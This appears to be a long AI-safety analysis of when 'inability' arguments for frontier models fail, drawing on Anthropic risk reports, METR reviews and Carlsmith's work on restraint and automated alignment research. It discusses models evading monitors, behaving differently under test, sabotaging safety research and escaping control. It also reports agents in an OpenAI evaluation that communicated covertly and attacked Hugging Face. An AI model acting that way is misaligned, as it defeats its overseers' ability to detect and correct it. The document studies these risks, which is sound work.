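In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic attributed the change to uncertainty rather than new evidence, and thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. Mowshowitz adds that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. These explanations are compatible, because the incidents gave Anthropic reason to trust its whole assessment less without refuting any particular claim.

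Mowshowitz thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but he doubts the value of the evidence. Much of it comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. He considers "very low" misleading at best and leans towards "medium". As he says, nobody has strictly defined these ratings, so some of the disagreement may be about words.

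METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Earlier in the year, METR had also agreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating for Opus 4.6, although it called several of the supporting claims weak (METR, 2026).

The October review offers limited independent support. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic presented, but they did not run a new test of whether the models can hide things. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR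 didn't change any of its conclusions during the process.

Anthropic also asked a model to review the draft. The Next Web reports that the model, an instance of Mythos 5, had access to internal messages, documents and code, and spent 24 minutes checking whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. Its review began with a disclosure of its conflict of interest. Such a review may catch omissions, but it can't add much confidence that a model lacks covert capabilities, because a model that had them could use them in the review.

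### How long the claim might last

Anthropic's inability claim has already narrowed a good deal. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) drew strong reassurance against harms that would require both long, highly reliable work and evading detection. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) still cited limits on its models' ability to work as agents and complete long software projects. By April, the claim rested only on limits in covertness and reliability. Developers have no obvious narrower claim to fall back on, because a model that can both do the harm and hide it is not unable in any useful sense.

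Several skills that make an assistant a better researcher would also help it conceal its actions. Planning a month of experiments involves judging which opportunities are worth taking and which should wait, and that judgment would also help it choose when to act covertly. An assistant that can predict its own mistakes saves its users a lot of checking, but the same self-knowledge would help it predict what it might give away. For alignment research in particular, developers want assistants that understand how language models reason and how monitors and audits fail. An assistant probably can't get very good at improving oversight without learning where oversight is weak.

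Still, a model that knows about a weakness may not be able to exploit it reliably without leaving a trace, and the April results suggest that this ability was still poor. The reliance on written reasoning may be the more durable obstacle. It could weaken if larger models can do more within a single pass, or if training teaches them to keep certain subjects out of the text. To avoid the latter, Anthropic tries not to train on the chain of thought, but a technical error exposed it to the reward process in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The company doesn't know how much difference this made.

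Anthropic says another limitation of its argument is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might shift abruptly with scale. Mowshowitz expects such tipping points. A model that understood the consequences of getting caught might not act until well after it had become able to hide, so the developer would get no warning from failed attempts.

If a later test revealed strong covert capabilities, the developer would have to work out when they first appeared. Every clean record since then would be much weaker evidence, including the records of any safety research the assistant had done.

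## Fourth view: usefulness and danger cannot be kept apart for long

Stronger testing, selective training and relying on a model being bad at concealment can each sustain some inability argument for a while. Supporters of the fourth view think none of them can do so indefinitely, because the developer is trying to build a better researcher, and a good enough researcher will be able to do serious harm however it was built.

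### Why a better researcher is a more dangerous one

Good alignment research takes a wide range of skills. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets the milestone of AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such a system would need to come up with ideas, criticise them, choose experiments and interpret the results. Developers are unlikely to get all these abilities from a collection of narrow skills, so they end up improving the assistant's general ability to reason, plan and recover from mistakes.

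An assistant with more general ability is more able to cause harm. Alignment research also involves subjects that could help an assistant do so, such as human psychology, game theory and computer security. Carlsmith concedes that this makes alignment research riskier to automate than a narrower science. He thinks the extra risk is worth taking, partly because the ordinary internet text used to train models already covers these subjects. That may be a good reason to use the models, but it doesn't help a developer show that they can't do harm.

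With an AI research threshold, the developer has to limit the same ability that makes the model useful. A comment on *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company says it is "strongly incentivized" to have its models replace, as far as possible, both the technical skills and the research judgement of its technical staff. An inability argument for AI research is therefore a claim that the company has not yet succeeded at something it is trying hard to do.

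If all this is right, danger rises with usefulness, but selective training can still slow the rise. Suppose ordinary progress adds 3 points a month to an assistant's hacking score and the developer has a margin of 15 points, which would last five months. If selective training cuts the rise to 1 point a month, the margin lasts fifteen months. Supporters of selective training would call the extra ten months a success, while supporters of the fourth view would ask what the developer plans to do after the margin runs out.

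This view is strongest for AI research thresholds and weakest for harms that depend on rare knowledge, such as making a pathogen. The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous might therefore hold for one harm for years after it has failed for another.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Even if usefulness and danger rise together, an assistant might become very useful before it becomes too dangerous. In an earlier essay, *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith calls the period between these two points the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". AI systems in this period are capable enough to radically improve people's ability to handle AI risk, provided people can get them to do this work, but they have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place.

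The last condition makes the sweet spot different from the range that an inability argument covers. An inability argument has to hold without safeguards, while Carlsmith's sweet spot takes them into account. He is also concerned with only one outcome, the disempowerment of humanity, and a model far from capable of that could still help someone make a biological weapon. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, could therefore be inside the sweet spot even though one of its inability arguments had failed. Developers can also widen the sweet spot by improving their countermeasures, perhaps with help from AI, but they can't extend an inability argument that way.

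Carlsmith cares about this period because he thinks capabilities could advance very quickly after it, once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. If safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few, it will probably fall behind. He wants developers to use AI labour to make more capable systems safe, then use those systems for the next round of safety work.

He isn't confident that the sweet spot exists. By the time AI systems can radically improve safety, they may already be able to disempower humanity despite the countermeasures. In a footnote he allows that they could even reach the dangerous level first. He gives a partial answer in his essay on automating alignment research. AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of expert alignment research, not least because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors.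 This suggests that the research ability won't arrive much later than the danger, but not that it will arrive early enough to be used safely.

The sweet spot might also exist but not last long enough. Its duration depends on the range of ability it covers and how fast models improve. If it covers 10 points on some scale of ability, it lasts five months when models gain 2 points a month and two months when they gain 5. Carlsmith expects systems in the sweet spot to be good enough to drive rapid progress in AI if people use them for that, so models may start improving faster just as the period begins. He also worries that AI will be able to automate work on capabilities well before it can automate work on safety.

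Or developers might have the time but fail to get useful research out of the models. They may be unable to tell good work from bad, or the models may sabotage safety research in particular. Carlsmith adds that it might be hard to know when the sweet spot has begun.

Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues (2024), who argue that people have to achieve alignment before they can safely use AI to work on it. He also says the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want humans with enhanced intelligence to do the work instead, which would probably require a long pause. If these critics are right, a model weak enough to be safe is too weak to help much with the hard part of alignment. Carlsmith doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before seriously trying to use it.

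There may be several sweet spots. Carlsmith suggests, for instance, that AI might be able to help people coordinate at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires. But he mostly simplifies, deliberately, by treating capability as a single quantity. If capability is instead several abilities, the length of the useful period depends on which of them improve first, and a developer can partly influence that by improving abilities selectively.

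### Holding capability down

Some people conclude that developers should slow down so that the useful period lasts longer. Carlsmith calls this capability restraint. He sketches a strategy in which developers reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as they can, and do as much safety work as possible. They could stay there by limiting what they add to a model, how much computation they use, or which models they build.

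A limit on additions is the easiest limit for one company to adopt, but it does little to support an inability argument. If a company has already built a powerful harness and then forbids its staff to use it, the ban is only a safeguard. It might prevent accidents, but a thief with both the model and the harness could ignore it. Not training a model supports the argument better, because nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist or give it better tools.

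Computation is easier for outsiders to check than most other parts of AI development. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith points out that advanced chips come from a small number of companies and that large training runs need expensive data centres. (He works at Anthropic, but the essay gives only his own views.) Better algorithms weaken limits on computation over time. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader paused, someone with 10% of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and someone with 1% in about four and a half. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, or faster if AI did more of the research.

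A limit on the size of training runs might also miss capable models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and often far less, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The same report describes a proposal that avoids this problem by limiting a result of training instead. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before further training. He proposed that laboratories agree on a limit based on this measure and keep to it until they are good enough at monitoring and understanding their models. Such a limit would account for better algorithms as well as larger training runs. But it would apply to the model before anyone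 added scaffolding, tools or further training, so two research assistants within the same limit could differ greatly in ability.

If developers can sustain only a limited amount of restraint, Carlsmith sees a case for saving it for the sweet spot, when a year's delay would also allow a year of AI-driven safety research. An earlier pause would allow mostly human research. But he doubts that restraint is limited in this way, because practicing it might make later restraint easier. He also thinks people are right to distrust a developer that races ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the related problem that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so.

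Carlsmith also estimates how large a benefit would justify a delay. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, and the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year. Suppose safe superintelligence would remove both risks. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give future generations. If a year of research cut that risk from 10% to 8%, the delay would easily be worthwhile. After several years, each further year might lower the risk by much less. Carlsmith concludes that an ideally coordinated world would probably delay for years, but he thinks the case for decades is weaker.

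### What restraint costs

Restraint can prevent some of the safety research it is meant to protect, because a developer that freezes its assistant gives up whatever a better one would have discovered. Carlsmith acknowledges that heavy reliance on restraint would stall the cycle in which safe systems help make stronger ones safe. He therefore wants any pause to allow automated alignment research, including access to sufficiently capable models and enough computing power to run them. But a system with that access could also do capabilities research, so someone would have to check what it was working on.

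Competition may be a greater obstacle. A company that slows down alone can safely delay only for as long as its lead over competitors, which may be short if everyone is racing. When OpenAI was delaying Astra's release in August 2026, an AI analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first unless it also paused internally.

Carlsmith thinks people are often too pessimistic about races. In his example, extinction is 50% likely if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% likely if its rival does, and 10% likely if both hold back. If the rival is racing, you have a reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points of risk, which could easily outweigh the benefit of winning. Each side then wants to do whatever the other does, so a credible agreement could last without much enforcement. This assumes both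 sides believe the risk is real, and Carlsmith notes that a government that didn't might race regardless.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about regulation within one country, where a regulator could require a safety case before a company moved to the next level. Between rival countries, the same arrangement could force each to show its most valuable secrets to inspectors who might pass them on. Enforcement might also concentrate dangerous amounts of power in one government or coalition, and democracies that slowed down could fall behind authoritarian states. Carlsmith thinks these problems could outweigh the benefits of some forms of restraint, even while a real risk of misalignment remained.

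### Stronger models that stay inside the company

A company can appear to be holding back while it uses its strongest model to speed up its own research. Anthropic, for example, said that Model 2 is one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and does not intend to release. According to Axios, the company uses both Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

Model 2's advantage is clearest in research. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general index of capability it was only 1.5 points ahead, which he equates with about a month of progress. He suggests that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal work, or withheld it because release could cause harm or help competitors. Anthropic's statement to Axios does not establish which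 explanation is right, so the decision to withhold the model is weak evidence that the company is restraining itself.

Later internal models appear to be further ahead. 凤凰网 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published results in December for three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast.

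Keeping a model inside the company reduces some dangers. Outsiders can't ask it for help with an attack, and competitors can't train their own models on its answers. But the company still has to worry about theft and about what the model does with access to internal systems. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. And if the company uses the model to build its successor, keeping it off the market may not lengthen the useful period and could even shorten it.

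Internal use also makes public inability arguments less informative. A company might show convincingly that its released model is too weak to automate AI research while using a stronger one internally. Estimating how much of the useful period remains requires knowing about the stronger model.

### Accepting that inability arguments will end

Another conclusion is that developers should expect inability arguments to fail and prepare replacement arguments now. Around the start of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year" (Transformer, *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*). Part of the evidence was that models were quickly catching up with experts. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet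 access.

His forecast was about right for biological weapons. The Next Web reports that in May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to stop them helping anyone build such a weapon, so it was no longer relying on inability alone. For other harms the forecast was too early. In October 2025, Anthropic still judged Claude Opus 4 to be below its AI research threshold. In August 2026, about a year and a half after the forecast, Anthropic was still using the inability argument for that threshold because it did not think AI had yet doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI had no model at the Critical level for cybersecurity until Astra in September 2026.

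A developer that prepared in 2025 for the failure of the argument that its models were too weak to be dangerous would not have wasted its effort, even if the argument did not fail until later. Anthropic, for example, wrote its October 2025 pilot report to practise the evidence and arguments it expected to need once a model crossed the AI research threshold. It did not yet rely on the report to meet its own policy, so it could find mistakes in the report's argument before they mattered. It also asked METR to review the report.

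Control is likely to be the first replacement for the argument that models are too weak to be dangerous. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that developers would move from arguing that a model can't do dangerous things to arguing that it can't do them while people are watching very closely. To test the second argument, evaluators assume that the model wants to defeat the safeguards and look for plans that would work. Chan said at the time that the field was "not at all" ready.

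A model's inability can still be part of these safeguards. Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passes some risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. The weaker model's limits help protect users of the stronger one, as long as the system recognises the risky requests.

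Safeguards also work only when they are switched on. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor conversations without its bioweapon filters between May 2025 and April 2026. A mistake like this does no harm if the model is unable to help anyone make a bioweapon.

Control will probably not be enough for much more capable systems. Carlsmith describes a later "spicy zone", in which AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. Developers would then need to argue that their systems are safe because they are aligned, which Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument. People who hold this view want developers to work on such arguments now, while their models are still fairly weak.

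The two conclusions are compatible, and Carlsmith supports acting on both. He wants to automate alignment research because he doubts the world will manage a very long pause, and he wants restraint because even automated research takes time. He disagrees with advocates who would abandon technical alignment work and campaign only for a ban. If nobody learned how to make stronger models safe during a pause, developers would be in much the same position when it ended.

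### Whether a short period could be enough

A supporter of automated research can reply that the useful period doesn't have to last long, since AI assistants are fast and easy to copy. If a developer ran 1,000 assistants for three months, each working five times as fast as a person, the assistants would do 1,250 researcher-years of work. If alignment mostly needs more research, those three months might be enough.

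But people would have to know which results to trust. In three months, fifty human reviewers can do only 12.5 years of checking, or one hour of checking for every hundred hours of human-equivalent work. That might be enough for problems a computer can grade, but most of the output from research that depends on judgement could remain unchecked. Some experiments also take weeks no matter how many assistants there are, and the assistants may all need the same computing power.

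Carlsmith suggests starting with research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof. Assistants could then use it to improve the methods for checking everything else, such as ways to detect scheming or to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar tasks. A short period of this work could be valuable even if it didn't solve alignment, because it might produce clear evidence that the next model would be dangerous, which would help people argue for slowing down. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush through the research while capabilities were rising quickly.

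Developers also don't need to solve the whole problem at once. In his essay on restraint, Carlsmith prefers a standard that developers have to meet before each new level of capability, and argues against imagining one pause after which AI is safe for good. Suppose three months of research lets a developer safely handle models up to 5 points stronger than its current one. It could then build a model 3 points stronger and use that for the next round of research. It would have to hold back a model 8 points stronger until the research caught up, even if a competitor already had a similar one.

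## Do the same improvements raise research usefulness and dangerous ability together?

How much research a developer can get done before its inability arguments fail depends partly on how much a better harness or a bigger budget improves an assistant's research, and how much it improves the assistant's hacking. The developer could measure both gains. Supporters of selective improvement are right only if one often improves without the other, while the view that usefulness and danger can't be separated for long holds only if the two nearly always improve together.

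There seems to be no published study that improves one model step by step and measures both its research usefulness and its dangerous ability at each step. The closest evidence is on larger budgets, where British government testers ran some of the same models on both kinds of task. The evidence on scaffolding, tools, further training and teams of agents comes from separate studies, usually of different models.

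### A common unit for the two gains

Ten points on a research test and ten points on a hacking test can represent very different amounts of progress. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed comparing such gains using a unit called compute-equivalent gain, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* presents. An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

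Let P(C) be the score of an unenhanced model trained with computation C. If an enhancement raises the score to s, and C′ is the training computation at which P(C′) = s, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Suppose ten times the training computation normally adds 8 points to a research score and 16 points to a hacking score, and a new harness adds 8 points to each. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of computation, the harness has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 for research but only about 3.2 for hacking, even though it adds the same number of points to both. A developer that got the same research improvement by training a bigger model would have added 8 more points to the hacking score than the harness did. If the two compute-equivalent gains had been equal, using the harness to improve research ability would have been no safer than training a bigger model.

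According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, Davidson's team found that some techniques improved models as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training computation would. Those figures are for models from 2023 and mainly indicate how large the gains can be. A developer would need separate figures for research and for each harm.

### Larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) study that combined larger budgets with repeated submissions, covers six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of them AISI told the model whether its answers were right.

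None of the five main benchmarks measures AI research directly. FrontierMath (expert mathematics), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) test skills that research needs. The other two are Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical advice). AISI increased the budgets by very different factors, so the gains are easier to compare as points per tenfold increase, again assuming that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the budget.

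| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

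TerminalBench seems barely affected, but its budget rose by only about a third. The estimate of 9 points is shaky because it extrapolates from that small increase, though AISI also judged that all six models were still improving when they hit the limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain too, since it comes from 12 tasks and varied a lot between models.

AISI tested hacking with 71 capture-the-flag challenges and a budget of 50 million tokens. All ten models it tried were still improving at that limit. Four of them (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) also took the main tests, so AISI has both sets of scores for them under nearly the same enhancement. Extra tokens were still improving all four models' command-line work and hacking at the limits AISI set.

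This is probably the best direct evidence that the gains occur together, but it is weaker than it looks. AISI had collected the hacking data separately, and it always told the models when they had succeeded at hacking. This feedback can make a big difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the models knew whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they didn't.

Outside a test, an attacker gets much of this feedback automatically, but a researcher working on a question that nobody can grade does not. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, suggests that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, as in code, hacking and mathematics, and may help less where feedback is missing or slow. The flat HealthBench scores fit this pattern, but a small language model marked the answers, which could partly explain the result.

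If AISI is right, larger budgets can increase danger more than usefulness, because they would add a good deal to hacking ability and less to research that depends on judgement.

AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the strongest models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation when it runs to perform as well. At that ratio, AISI's twentyfold increase has about the same effect as 8.5 times as much training. This figure is rough because the ratio varies between tasks, but a research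 team could get a gain of that size by changing one setting.

Two comparisons of hacking with software work give different results. AISI found that across 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the tokens an agent needs grow almost in proportion to the time a person would take. In both sets, a task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A larger token budget should therefore let agents complete longer tasks of both kinds, with task length growing at a similar rate, though the two sets of data come from different groups of models.

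In the other comparison, METR (2026) ran Opus 4.5 on software tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Going from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the model's time horizon. But Opus 4.5 was one of the models still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's hacking challenges. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. It also notes that, given METR's results, some software tasks may benefit less from larger budgets. The harnesses and tasks differed, so the contrast may come from the tests rather than from hacking itself. Still, a research team might quadruple its assistant's token budget and make it better at hacking without improving its software work.

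AI agents have fallen short on long research tasks before. In 2024 METR compared agents with 61 human experts on seven machine learning research tasks. The agents outperformed the experts when both had two hours but fell behind when both had eight. Those agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

### Scaffolding and tools

Most of the recent evidence on scaffolding is about useful work. Gundlach and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs the same model in more than one scaffold. The tests include CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published papers, and ScienceAgentBench, which consists of scientific data analysis tasks. In some cases, a scaffold built for the test matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. After allowing for cost and differences between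 tests, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

A scaffold's effect depended heavily on the task. On ScienceAgentBench, a self-debugging scaffold made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, switching to a specialised scaffold helped some models and made others worse. Claude Code did exceptionally well with Claude models on CORE-Bench, but when METR compared it with a very simple loop on software tasks, the two performed about equally well. METR resampled its results many times to see how much was luck, and Claude Code did better in 50.7% of the samples. OpenAI's harness, Codex, beat METR's other scaffold in 14.5% of samples.

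These uneven effects give the second view some support, because a harness that helps only with certain tasks could help with research and not with attacks. But Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised scaffolds may only suit the quirks of one test. An attacker would also want the debugging scaffold that worked consistently, since attack code usually needs debugging too.

The most striking figure for dangerous ability is still GPT-4 Turbo's jump in exploiting memory errors, which Barnett and Thiergart cite. Comparing it with METR's result doesn't show that scaffolds help hacking more than software work, because METR was comparing two good scaffolds, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's jump started from almost complete failure on the test.

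The effect of tools is even harder to assess, because Gundlach and colleagues could not separate it from the effects of memory, prompts and the other parts of a scaffold. Anthropic's August 2026 trial of removing internet access doesn't settle the question either, because it did not measure hacking.

### Further training

METR's 2024 study was an early attempt to measure how much post-training enhancements improve an agent's performance. METR built agents on several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and gave them a mixture of fairly easy tasks, partly to find out how wide a safety margin ought to be. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, OpenAI's own later training raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to prompts and tools brought smaller gains that were not statistically significant. This was reassuring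 about outsiders with modest resources, but a developer's research team can do the kind of training that produced the larger gain.

A newer example comes from hacking. Anthropic gave AISI two successive checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI reports that the later one completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Testers who had examined only the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated the later one, which has the same name.

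The cleanest recent measurement of usefulness compares two whole models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

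Across generations, usefulness and danger have clearly risen together. AISI found that models went from completing apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. Their success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. The fourth view predicts this. But a new generation usually brings more computation, new data and new training methods at once, and companies try to make it better at nearly everything, so the trend doesn't show that any one kind of training has to raise both abilities. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, so even broad progress is uneven.

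Research usefulness is easiest to separate from dangerous ability when the danger depends on specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on unrelated text does not teach it the dangerous biology it never learned. Hacking is harder to separate because it relies on the programming skills that a research assistant uses routinely.

### Many agents at once

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* explains that an operation against a real target can take an expert weeks or months. Most hacking tests pose a single problem, so Irregular also scores long chains of tasks. Teams of agents widen the gap between tests and real operations because they can pursue several lines of attack and share what works.

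In July 2026, agents in a hacking evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, describes five agents that built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. A test of one agent would not have predicted any of this, because it would have had no other agents to exchange messages with.

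The number of agents alone could explain some of their success. If each agent had only a 0.2% chance of finding a way in, 1,200 independent attempts would have about a 91% chance of at least one success. Testers could separate the effect of numbers from that of cooperation by running the same number of agents with and without a way to communicate. Cooperation probably mattered, given what METR and OpenAI describe. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a similar, smaller case in which one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made against the same target.

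Sharing results may help research in the same way, as the forum in Anthropic's August study suggested. In both research and attacks, one agent's partial success saves the others from repeating the work. It is hard to see how a developer could offer that benefit for experiments without also offering it for attacks.

### What the separate studies can support

Separate studies can show that an improvement raises a dangerous ability, which is enough to refute the assumption that larger budgets or more agents are harmless changes to a research setup. They can also give a rough idea of how large the rise might be.

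They can't show how much danger comes with a given gain in usefulness, which is what the second and fourth views disagree about. The size of each gain depends on where the scores start, as well as on differences between the models. A model that already solves 95% of the research tasks can gain at most 5 points on them, while its hacking score might rise by 30. Someone who looked only at points would think the improvement was almost purely dangerous. With easier hacking tasks and harder research tasks, the same improvement could look almost purely useful.

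Still, the results favour different views for different harms. The hacking results favour the fourth view, and larger budgets may even raise hacking ability faster than some kinds of useful work. For harms that need rare knowledge, the results favour the second view. For an AI research threshold, there is little to measure because the useful and dangerous abilities are nearly the same. The effects of scaffolding are the least certain, because they vary so much by task and nobody seems to have tested the specialised research scaffolds on dangerous tasks.

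### One model, a ladder of improvements and two scores

A developer or a testing institute could answer the question much more directly by adding improvements to one model, one at a time, and measuring its research and hacking ability after each. It could then use scores from smaller and larger models with the same basic training to convert both results into compute-equivalent gains. The invented numbers below show what the results might look like, with each gain measured from the first rung.

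| Rung, with everything above it included | Research gain | Hacking gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop with a command line | 1 | 1 |
| Tools for running experiments | 2 | 1.2 |
| Research harness | 5 | 3 |
| Ten times the token budget | 12 | 20 |
| Ten agents that share results | 25 | 45 |
| Fine-tuning on records of research | 60 | 50 |

In this example, the harness multiplies both gains by 2.5, so it is no better than training a bigger model. The larger budget multiplies the research gain by 2.4 and the hacking gain by almost 7. Fine-tuning also multiplies the research gain by 2.4 but barely changes the hacking gain. A developer with these results would want the tools and the fine-tuning, but would think hard about the larger budget. It would have to test that combination separately, because fine-tuning might help less, or add more danger, without the steps before it.

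The second view predicts several rungs like the fine-tuning one. The fourth predicts that gains in usefulness and dangerous ability will stay close at nearly every rung. A mixed pattern seems more likely than either, and would be more useful to a developer than a single average.

The research score should include tests of people working with the assistant. METR's fixed-task design would suit this well. Testers would randomly assign researchers to different rungs, give them all the same problem, and compare how long each group takes to reach the same result. Some of the problems should be ones that no computer can grade, and experts should mark those answers without knowing which setup produced them. Otherwise the experiment would measure only research that a computer can grade, which is the kind that most resembles hacking.

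To test hacking, testers would need the same non-refusing model and adapted harness that the first view requires. The model should get the same budget and amount of feedback on both kinds of task, except where the real activities differ. Biology and AI research would each need a separate score. The upper rungs, especially those with many agents, might be dangerous enough to need strict isolation.

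None of this would be expensive for the companies involved. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. Five attempts at each of 71 challenges on each of six rungs would take 2,130 runs and cost about $21,000, although teams of agents would cost more. Hiring twenty researchers per rung for eight hours each, at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid in its August study, would add $144,000.

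The developer would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a token budget that added little danger to last year's assistant could add a lot to this year's.

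## Can assessments keep up with the assistants developers use?

Testing an assistant at a higher strength than it has in normal use sets a limit on its abilities only if it still fails some of the tests. Anthropic's best models now pass most of the company's own tests of AI research. During 2026 the company came to rely less on those tests, turning first to a staff survey and later to estimates of how fast its models were improving. METR reviewed the case at each stage, so the public record of how the tests stopped working is unusually full.

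### February: sixteen opinions in place of tests

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. It reasoned that a model unable to do an entry-level researcher's job could not automate the work of the whole company. Anthropic worried that automated research might speed up AI development enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that models with dangerous goals might use it to escape human control.

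The task tests gave this argument little support. A test is saturated when models score so well that it can no longer show what they can't do. In one of Anthropic's internal test suites, the model has to improve machine learning code and train small models. Opus 4.6 saturated or nearly saturated most of those tasks. A second suite uses scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Its designer had judged that a model scoring below 0.6 could not be as good as an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

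METR had a similar problem with the tests behind its time-horizon estimates. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder, so one lucky success changes the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR therefore stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range.

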